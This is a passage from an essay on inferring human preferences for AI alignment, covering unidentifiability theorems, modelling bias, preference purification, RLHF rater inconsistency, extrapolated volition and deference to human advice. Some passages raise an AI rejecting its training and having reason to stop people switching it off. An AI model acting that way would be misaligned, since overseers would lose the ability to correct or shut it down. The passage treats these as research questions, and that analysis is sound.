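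Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate ambiguities in how a reward function is written from those caused by too few observations. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what a person should do, so nobody needs to resolve that ambiguity. If two different goals would lead a rational agent to act the same way in one environment, researchers can tell them apart by observing the agent in a few more well-chosen environments. This doesn't work when the planner is also unknown, because for every goal there is still a planner that fits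 all the new behaviour.

The person could lose a lot as a result. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this loss by regret, the gap between what an assistant achieves for someone and the best it could have achieved. Using a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out. For example, if the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to hide the smoker's cigarettes or buy him more, it has an even chance of doing the opposite of what he wants, so its expected regret is half of the worst possible whichever he wants.

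### Five readings of one smoker

Suppose that the smoker faces only two situations. In a shop he can buy cigarettes or walk out without them, and he buys. When a friend asks, he can say that he wants to stop or that he is happy as he is, and he says that he wants to stop. At least five readings fit:

| Reading | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Health scores higher than smoking | Pursues the goals but gives in to cravings |
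| No goals | Every action scores 0 | Buys, and says he wants to stop, whatever the goals are |
| Perfectly rational | Buying and saying he wants to stop each score 1, the alternatives 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Buying and saying he wants to stop each score −1, the alternatives 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Reverse of the sensible | The sensible scores with their signs changed | Does for any goals what the sensible planner would do for the opposite goals |

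All five readings predict the same behaviour, but an assistant would act differently on each. On the sensible reading, it would help him quit. On the second, it would have nothing to do. On the third, it would keep him supplied with cigarettes and with friends who ask about them. On the fourth, it would try to prevent both the purchases and the confessions, and on the fifth, it would try to ruin his health.

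The natural response is to prefer the simplest reading, as scientists do with theories. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a reading as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, which is a standard way to make Occam's razor precise. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Every reading generates the policy, and it takes very little extra code to apply the planner to the reward function. So no reading can be much simpler than the policy itself.
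2. Given the policy, a programmer can build the second, third and fourth readings with very little extra code. The no-goals reading attaches a score of 0 to everything. The perfectly rational one gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy does and searches for the highest score. The anti-rational one adds two minus signs.
3. These three "degenerate" readings are therefore among the simplest that exist.
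4. Two minus signs also turn any reading into its reverse, so a reading and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help exclude the degenerate no-goals reading, which runs as fast as the policy. The perfectly rational reading, which is also degenerate, looks slow because it has to run the policy once for every possible action to find the highest score. But Armstrong and Mindermann answer that a slightly cleverer planner could inspect the reward function's code, recognise that it only rewards following the policy, and run the policy once.

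They conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, and that it cannot get these from behaviour alone. They compare this to Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts alone. The comparison is loose, since what the smoker wants is presumably a fact about him. The theorem shows that this fact cannot be inferred from his behaviour alone.

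The result also complicates the argument from human irrationality, which assumes that a superintelligent system would simply see that people are irrational. On the perfectly rational reading, the smoker has never made a mistake, and on the no-goals reading, he has no goals to fail at. To judge him irrational, a machine must first decide what he wants, which requires a normative assumption. An assistant has to make that decision because it acts on the reward function, but an independent agent may never need to, because it can anticipate or exploit the smoker using the policy alone.

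### How much the theorem proves

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the result depends on the language too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages "0" stands for the sensible reading and every other reading takes pages. Changing languages alters every length by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. So they restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate and reversed readings add only a few symbols. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but the operations are elementary, such as looping through the actions to find the highest score. A designer could instead choose a language with short words for craving, regret and willpower, as a system trained on human writing might in effect do. The sensible reading might then be the shortest, but only because the vocabulary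 contained the normative assumptions.

The theorem shows that the degenerate readings are close to the minimum complexity, but it has a larger gap, which is that it does not show the sensible reading is more complex than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture informally that it is, and give three arguments. First, a sensible reading contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper has to include the size of that bias and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of irrationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions, so any particular reading contains choices that the behaviour does not determine. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without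 finding one.

These arguments are weak. Human behaviour is very complicated, so the sensible reading could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate it. If a brain contains something like goals and something like a flawed planner, describing those two parts might be the most compact way to describe its behaviour, much as the laws of motion and the planets' starting positions compactly describe their orbits. The degenerate readings would then be slightly longer, because each would have to include the sensible one to reproduce the policy. Physicists have not finished their search either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide in physics.

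The reversed reading is harder to rule out. Under a rule that halves a reading's probability for every extra bit of length, a reading three bits longer than its rival starts with an eighth of the rival's probability. Observing more behaviour never changes that ratio, because both readings predict the same behaviour. A pair of superfluous minus signs is harmless in physics, where the predictions come out the same, but could be catastrophic in an assistant that acts on the reversed reading.

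A designer could exclude the reversal with one small assumption, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This is plausible, but it doesn't come from observing people. Other bad readings would also remain, such as the hybrids Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which use the no-goals reading in some situations and the perfectly rational one in the rest.

### Looking inside

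The theorem is about behaviour, but a superintelligent system might also be able to examine brains. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to consider this possibility. Alice's two kings and the shared cards give her a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only with the two remaining tens, which he is unlikely to hold, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and she chooses to call, which ends the hand and pays the winner.

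Alice may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites but lead to the same action. We could tell them apart by looking at her algorithm. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, whereas if she wants Bob, she estimates it from his manner and calls if it is below a half.

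Most people would expect to learn which Alice they were dealing with by watching her play more hands, especially hands in which she knew Bob's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a follow-up post, agrees that this would remove most of the doubt, but attributes this to the normative assumptions that people share when they interpret one another. An observer without those assumptions could explain the new hands with another strange planner.

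Evidence from inside Alice's brain can rule out interpretations of her behaviour that watching her play never could. If her brain compares outcomes in an elaborate way, a planner that consults no goals is a poor description of it. But the poker programs are easy to read because a programmer gave their variables names such as "Bob's behaviour" and "probability of winning". Brains have no such labels, so someone has to decide which pattern of activity is a desire and which is a habit or a prediction. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could supply part of this meaning, since they can show to some extent how a brain handles a particular concept or image. For the smoker, a scan might show a strong response to cigarettes and a separate plan to give them up. Someone would still have to decide whether the response is part of what he wants or an obstacle to it.

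### Building human errors into the model

Researchers who want working methods state their normative assumptions openly. Evans and colleagues assumed that people discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of an outcome at delay d by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. If the same choice is thirty days away, the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ $3.23 now and the $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

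They applied this to simulated diners walking through a small grid of streets. A "naive" diner sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A "sophisticated" diner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour suggests that she prefers the café but expects to give in if she passes the doughnuts, since otherwise she would have no reason to avoid them. But she might instead have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing that it was closed. The program assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases.

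In one test, a diner ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues put the same question to 50 people, and 54 per cent (plus or minus 7 points) chose the café. That is some evidence against inferring that people most value what they most often choose, but it is hardly a consensus. The program also assumes that the diner's real preferences are the ones she has before discounting. This is a normative assumption that the judges may not all have shared, because someone might regard impatience as part of what she wants.

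Even if we model a person's discounting correctly, their behaviour may not be enough to infer what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) analyses agents who discount hyperbolically or in other ways that make them inconsistent over time. It proves that behaviour generally does not reveal enough about such an agent's rewards to identify the best policy for it.

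### When errors are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's preferences are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. A perfectly rational person always chooses tea over coffee, whether she slightly prefers tea or can't stand coffee. A noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses tea about 52 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.1 units more to her, and about 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 3 units more, so an observer can infer how strongly she prefers tea from how often she chooses coffee.

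Chan and colleagues tested this by simulation, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function and so can't check whether an inferred one is right. They altered the standard equation for optimal planning one part at a time to produce agents that were short-sighted, too optimistic or convinced that they controlled chance events. A program that knew the exact form of an agent's irrationality then inferred which of 64 reward functions the agent had. Across 20 small random decision problems, every type of irrationality except a distorted response to gains and losses had some setting at which the program inferred the reward function more accurately than it did from a perfectly rational agent.

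A driving simulation gave the same result. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function, so the program gained only 0.004 units of information from their behaviour, out of a possible 1.386. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed swung off the road to overtake, and the gain rose to 0.696, about half the maximum.

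The benefit depends on knowing what kind of error to expect. When Chan and colleagues' program treated biased agents as noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias was often enough, even when the assumed strength was wrong. So a machine that understands people's irrationality may still be able to infer what they want, and a superintelligent system could presumably understand human error far better than psychologists do. But the simulated agents' planner was known, whereas for real people a machine has to infer both the planner and the goals from the same behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains.

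### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the machine is given the person's goals in some of the tasks. They tested the approach on 12 kinds of simulated agent, six of them noisy, moving through grids. They measured how much of the maximum reward a machine could earn for the agent by acting on the goals it had inferred.

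When the network was given the goals in some tasks, it earned 89.5 per cent on average. When it was first trained to imitate a rational agent and then adjusted to fit the data, it earned 86.4 per cent. Networks that assumed noisy rationality throughout earned 79.7 per cent, and those that assumed perfect rationality earned 67.0 per cent. Without the initial training on a rational agent, the same learning method earned only 2.6 per cent. This comes close to demonstrating the theorem, because a network with no constraint on its planner inferred goals that were almost worthless to the agent.

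The researchers were still disappointed, because neural networks plan imprecisely. An exact planning formula that assumed the agent was rational earned 98.1 per cent with perfectly rational agents, and at least 87.5 per cent with every biased agent that was free of noise. It did much worse with some noisy agents, earning 8.7 per cent with one whose only fault was noise. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about bias.

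Much of the later work follows that advice by modelling particular errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for limits on attention, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) models people as looking further ahead in some situations than in others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who neglect some aspects of a task while showing a robot how to do it. The robot treats the person as more reliable about some aspects than about others. It then asks for new demonstrations that focus on the neglected aspects, and gives these more weight where they are more trustworthy. For the smoker, that might mean relying more on what he does after someone has asked him to think about his lungs.

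*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred goals go wrong. Inferring goals still requires assumptions, but in some settings quite modest ones can be enough. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who repeatedly make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as a doctor weighing missed illnesses against false alarms. It proves that an observer can recover exactly how such a person trades off the two mistakes, even if the person decides suboptimally, and that greater uncertainty makes this easier. The method does assume that the person is weighing those two mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes another way to identify rewards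 exactly, which is to assume that some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every situation.

### Charity as a normative assumption

Philosophers studied a version of this problem decades before computer scientists did. Donald Davidson and David Lewis imagined a "radical interpreter" who knows all the physical facts about a person, including facts about the person's brain, and has to work out what that person believes, wants and means. Both held that the interpreter must presume a good deal of rationality, because rationality is part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should translate a speaker's sentences so that as many as possible of those she accepts are true. Under Lewis's rationalisation principle, the interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires according to which her behaviour maximises expected utility.

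*Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that existing decision theories do not let an interpreter work out what a person believes and wants. In the version that Davidson and Lewis relied on, a person's preferences determine only the product of probability and utility. An interpreter who knew all her preferences might still be unable to tell whether she thinks snow is more likely in London or in Copenhagen. Stronger theories determine her beliefs uniquely, but one requires her to have preferences about impossible acts, such as an act with the same consequence whether or not a meteorite has wiped out humanity. Another starts from how confident she is of some things compared with others, which the interpreter cannot observe.

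Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, replies that critics often overstate how much rationality Lewis required. Lewis thought that people approximate ideal rationality but take shortcuts, and that everyone knows this. The interpreter need only presume "near-enough" rationality, meaning that a person is more rational than irrational overall but can still make mistakes.

Charity rules out the reading on which the smoker systematically defeats his own aims, and the no-goals reading is false if he has any preferences at all. But the most charitable of the five readings of his actions is the perfectly rational one, on which he wants to buy cigarettes and wants to say that he would like to stop, because it finds no fault with anything he does. Lewis's weaker presumption permits the sensible reading but does not select it. To prefer that reading, an interpreter also needs a view about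 what people tend to want, on which health and the approval of friends are more likely goals than saying a particular sentence when asked.

If Davidson and Lewis are right, there is also a limit to how irrational a machine could find people. If someone's actions made no sense in the light of any plausible goals, there would be no basis for ascribing any preferences to him, even irrational ones. The smoker, by contrast, looks both ways before crossing the road to the tobacconist. An observer can recognise his smoking as a lapse only because so much else he does makes sense for a man who wants to live.

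## Whether true preferences lie beneath the errors

An assistant that hides the smoker's cigarettes treats buying them as a mistake. It is following something other than his choices, presumably what he really wants. Economists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Welfare economics, which assesses whether policies make people better off, traditionally assumed that people are better off when they get what they would choose. That assumption gives no clear answer when their choices contradict one another.

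### Removing the errors

The usual remedy is preference purification. An economist treats choices that violate reasonable standards of rationality as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and counts that as what the person really wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe several versions of this method and argue that it rests on a false picture of the mind.

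The best-known version of the view that true preferences lie beneath people's errors comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008). They call a decision bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They use this standard to defend policies that steer people's choices, which they say make people better off "as judged by themselves". By this standard, a smoker's true preference is what he would choose with complete self-control, presumably to quit.

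Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to stay closer to what people choose. They separate the objects on offer from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner considers irrelevant, such as where a cafeteria displays its cake. If someone picks fruit over cake whatever the conditions, fruit counts as better for her. If her choice varies, their criterion does not rank the two. To get more rankings, they suggest discarding choices made under "suspect" conditions, which impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she intends. Suppose a customer takes fruit at noon but cake at four o'clock, when she is exhausted. The basic criterion does not rank them, but if exhaustion makes the later choice suspect, only the earlier one remains, and fruit counts as better. Someone still has to make the normative assumption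 that exhaustion impairs her choice and does not simply give her a good reason to want cake.

Sometimes it is easy to tell what people truly prefer. Infante and colleagues mention households that buy energy from a supplier with a complicated tariff when another would sell them the same thing for less, and it is safe to assume that these households would rather pay less. It is harder to say what a coffee mug is worth to someone. In a 1990 experiment, students given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. But an AI assistant could not tell from these results whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

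### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. If economists could correct for the faulty psychology, they would find the inner agent's coherent preferences. But psychologists can explain, without mentioning any such agent, why a prominent display sells more cake. The display draws attention to some features of the cake, and people give more weight to features they attend to. Calling one way of distributing attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation.

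Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with System 2. They say its processes evolved later and seem mainly to support those of System 1, so there is no reason to expect System 2 to contain a full set of preferences of its own.

They illustrate their objection with a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect attention, memory, intelligence and self-control, and knows everything ever published. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, SuperReasoner's choices reveal what Joe really wants, so the display cannot affect them. But SuperReasoner might know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, and still find neither option better overall,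 like the job seeker who could not rank Lisbon and Oslo. He would also still be inclined, as Joe is, to take whatever is at the front, and no principle of sound reasoning forbids him to do so. If rationality did require him to rank the two, he would have to invent a ranking, and it is hard to see how Joe could already have had it.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, had a similar experience. He made the usual inconsistent choices in a version of the Allais problem with prizes half the size of those described earlier. He then asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000, found that he would not, and changed his preference between the third and fourth lotteries to match. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had only consulted a third preference that he felt surer of. Another person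 could reflect just as carefully, start from a different preference and revise the other choice.

They do allow a more modest use of the method. A doctor treating an unconscious patient, with only the patient's inconsistent survey answers to go on, may have to turn them into a single ranking. She can do so without claiming to have discovered what the patient wanted all along. An assistant that has to act could do the same, but it would then have less reason to overrule a patient who wakes up and disagrees.

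### Hausman's reply

The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered that purification does not need an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argued that these ordinary facts are enough to conclude that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and that he would rather have the fruit.

Infante and colleagues replied in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he regrets having to eat fruit if he has not brought enough money for cake. Asking him which situation shows his true self may not help, since his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

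This is a good reply for someone whose judgement shifts with his surroundings, but not everyone's does. If the smoker says when he wakes up, when he is with friends and even as he lights a cigarette that he wants to quit, we can reasonably conclude that he does, without any theory of an inner agent.

A defender of purification could also drop claims about psychological processes and define a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were coherent. This avoids the objection that psychologists have found no inner agent. But a person's attitudes can usually be made coherent in several ways, as was true of Lichtenstein's student, so this definition often fails to pick out one set of preferences.

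### Preferences made on the spot

In a 1995 article on the construction of preference, Paul Slovic argued that people form many of their preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, and do not have complete rankings beforehand. This would explain the preference reversals that he and Lichtenstein found.

Some of the answers people give may not express a preference at all. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and argue that the same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. People compare or rate a chatbot's answers, a program learns to predict their judgements, and developers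 train the chatbot to produce answers that the program scores highly. In tests on two sets of these judgements, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. If the inconsistency were only random noise, removing these raters should have had much less effect.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead showed the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

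These people had little reason to care which answer was better. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu also cites, participants noticed between a third and half of the swaps. So people seem to know their own views better on subjects that matter to them, though far from perfectly.

A constructed preference is not necessarily a mistake, since someone who settles on a career after a year of thought has constructed that preference too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that if a person picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time, she has a weak preference for A that is worth learning. If her answer depends on which option appears first, a machine should ignore that influence. But when people construct a preference in conversation with an assistant, its questions help determine what they come to prefer.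 *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if we measure a system's success only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences, we cannot tell whether it served people or changed what they wanted.

### What a better-informed self would want

Some philosophers go beyond removing errors and ask what a person would want if she knew much more. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids. This informed self, often called an ideal advisor, gives advice for the actual person's situation, so it might well want Lonnie to buy a guidebook that it does not need itself.

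Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to the goals of a superintelligent system. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His volition is for box B, so a helper who knows where the diamond is should give him that box. Yudkowsky's proposed machine would do the same for humanity. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, it would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, understood themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people, idealised in this way, would want the same things.

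Fred's case is easy because learning where the diamond is does not change his goal, but learning can also change what people care about. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that people can know some ways of life properly only by living them, and that knowing one can make it impossible to experience another. For example, an advisor who remembers many ways of life cannot experience what it is like to be an Amish person who may never have known any other. Connie Rosati adds in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much information might turn the advisor into a very different person, whose wishes the actual person would have no reason to accept.

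The order in which an advisor learns things could also matter. Suppose Ines is deciding whether to stay in her fishing village or train as a surgeon in the city, and her advisor must experience both lives. Considered alone, each life would get 10 points from her. But whichever life she experiences first becomes her standard for the second:

| Order of learning | Village | Surgery | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
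| Surgery, then village | 6, because it now seems slow | 10 | Train as a surgeon |
| Village, then surgery | 10 | 6, because it now seems lonely | Stay |

Both versions of Ines end up with the same information, and neither has reasoned badly. Erasing her memory of the first life before she experiences the second would not solve the problem, because she would need to recover both memories to compare them, and the order of recovery might matter too. Averaging the scores gives each life 8 points, but that tie results from someone's decision to average them.

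Yudkowsky's proposal has a partial answer, because it relies on wishes only where the extrapolation converges. A superintelligent system could simulate a person learning things in many different orders, and act only on the wishes she would have in every case. It would then leave Ines to make her own decision, which seems right. It might still conclude that nearly everyone would not want to be turned into paperclips. But the more a person learns, the less her idealised wishes may resemble her present ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether every cell in a large simulated grid could eventually die out. If enough learning would turn the first into the second, a machine that satisfied the computer scientist's curiosity would do little for the hunter-gatherer.

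### Whether evolution discredits human values

A machine might also distrust human values because of their origin, even if those values were consistent. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them, and selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it matched any truth about what is good.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an analogy inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments, all of them controversial, apply this reasoning either to particular values, such as favouring one's own group or wanting revenge, or to all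 moral values.

The baobab belief is open to this criticism because it is supposed to match a fact about trees. Learning that a taste for vanilla helped our ancestors find calories does not show that the taste is mistaken, because tastes are not supposed to match any fact. The criticism has more force against a belief that revenge is just. Some philosophers respond that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do. Dale and Saad reply that this gives moral beliefs only limited protection. If moral facts are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, and people would give up a belief once they learned how it evolved, then evidence about its origins is evidence against it.

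The argument matters to an assistant agent mainly if people would want to revise their values because of it. Otherwise, the assistant aims to satisfy the preferences people have, whatever caused them. The argument would be irrelevant to an independent agent whose only goal is to make paperclips, because that agent never relied on human values. The threat is greatest from a machine built to do what is morally right, because it might conclude that its makers were wrong about what is right.

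Dale and Saad note that an AI sensitive to the origins of values would know that people had helped to choose its own, and that those people were imperfectly rational products of natural selection who often influence others' values in ways unrelated to truth. It might therefore reject its training, much as children sometimes reject a strict religious upbringing. But this doubt would not give it better values. If a value is discredited by having causes unconnected with moral truth, the AI could not trust its own values over human ones unless it had some independent reason to think that its training had tracked the truth.

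Dale and Saad want AIs to err on the side of changing their values too little, because a wrong change could be catastrophic and a missed one can usually be corrected later. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. In one suggested test, three copies of GPT-4 (one utilitarian, one committed to moral duties and one to common sense) would receive fabricated evidence debunking the belief that premature death is bad. They would then vote on whether to kill a person for a slight increase in their budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. Under a unanimity rule, a single vote against would prevent the killing. But copies of one model might share the same blind spots, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that the method only suits situations where doing nothing is safe, unlike driving on a motorway.

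### Norms in place of preferences

If nobody can say what a person's true preferences are, a machine might do better to aim at something else. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong place to start because people derive them from values and reasons. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by several standards, then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may complete the first step and get stuck on the second. A record of her eventual choice would not show which standards she used or that she had trouble weighing them.

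Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that machines can learn from preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade off quality against price. But when people rate a chatbot's answer, they are usually judging how well it follows instructions, not what would be best for them overall. The researchers therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards.

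A pharmacist fills prescriptions, warns customers about dangerous combinations and refuses some requests without having to discover anyone's deepest wishes. An assistant with a similar role could remind a smoker of his plan to quit if he had asked it to, and otherwise not interfere with his smoking. It would not need to decide whether the plan or the craving reflects what he truly wants.

The people negotiating the standards are inconsistent too, and the wording of a question could affect what they agree to. But others can inspect and challenge public standards more easily than a machine's private estimate of what someone truly wants. The standards would also need revision. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises current training methods for fitting AI systems to a snapshot of people's preferences while people and the world keep changing, and a fixed list of norms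 would have the same fault. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still recommend following people's informed, reflective preferences where possible, so Ines's problem could return whenever an assistant's role includes advising on how to live.

### What ants would want

All these proposals assume that people can understand the options well enough to have preferences or agree on norms about them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer questions whether this holds for a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He imagines memoirs by humans who each serve ants in a different way.

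In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, and colonies die of an infection. In the second, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them and release them beside the colonies to be killed. Other memoirs describe safer arrangements that restrict what humans may do. Humans who may only inform the ants can tell them where to find food but cannot explain infection. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot develop a drug against the fungus. Each restriction that prevents something like the anteater farms also rules out help that the ants badly need.

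The last memoir comes closest to idealised preferences. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is any fact for the Council to discover, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The Council could instead decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would reflect the Council's view of what is good for ants more than what the ants want.

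Unlike ants, people can ask questions, and a machine could explain a great deal to them. Conitzer considers whether people could, with enough help, understand whatever mattered. He is not confident that they could, and notes that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after physicists developed it. When explanation works, the machine can ask people what they want instead of guessing what wiser versions of them would say. But it faces the Council's problem whenever explanation fails, even if people are perfectly rational, because consistent preferences among familiar options would not determine what they wanted from options they could not understand.

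## When an uncertain assistant defers to a fallible human

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants can ask. The answer may be wrong, because people misjudge what they want, misunderstand the question or reply carelessly. Decision theory implies that such an answer is still normally worth hearing if getting it takes no time or effort, and that under some conditions it is also worth obeying. This contradicts the argument from human irrationality, according to which a rational machine would disregard an answer that may be wrong.

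### Why bad advice is worth hearing

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth imagines a gambler at a racetrack. A charming stranger, who may be lying or clueless, offers to tell her which horse will win. Suppose there are two horses, she thinks they are equally likely to win, and a bet on either one gains $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't. Without advice she should not bet, because a bet loses 50 cents on average.

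If she thinks the stranger names the winner 80 per cent of the time, she can follow his tip and expect to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 40 cents. If she thinks he is right 60 per cent of the time, following the tip would lose 20 cents on average, so she doesn't bet and is no worse off for having listened. If she thinks he is right only 10 per cent of the time, she can bet on the other horse and expect to gain 70 cents, so an informant she knows to be terrible is more useful to her than a mediocre one.

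The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. If evidence is free, an agent's expected utility from looking at it before choosing is never lower than from choosing at once. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Let f(a, k) be what action a contributes to expected utility from the cases where the evidence is k. An agent that chooses now must take the same action for every k, so the most it can get is max Σ f(a, k). An agent that looks first can take the best action for each k and gets Σ max f(a, k). The second sum can't be smaller, because the agent that looks first could still take the same action every time. The two are equal only if one action is best whatever the evidence is.

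Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence the agent is unsure of, such as a half-heard answer. One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent's choice must not affect the probabilities of the things it is uncertain about. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that this condition often fails when the agent is playing against others.

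Good's proof depends on the gambler being free to ignore the stranger's advice. If she had promised to bet on whichever horse the stranger named, the 60 per cent stranger would cost her 20 cents on average. Deference, like that promise, removes the freedom to ignore advice, so a machine could value everything people tell it and still have reason to stop them from switching it off.

### The off-switch game

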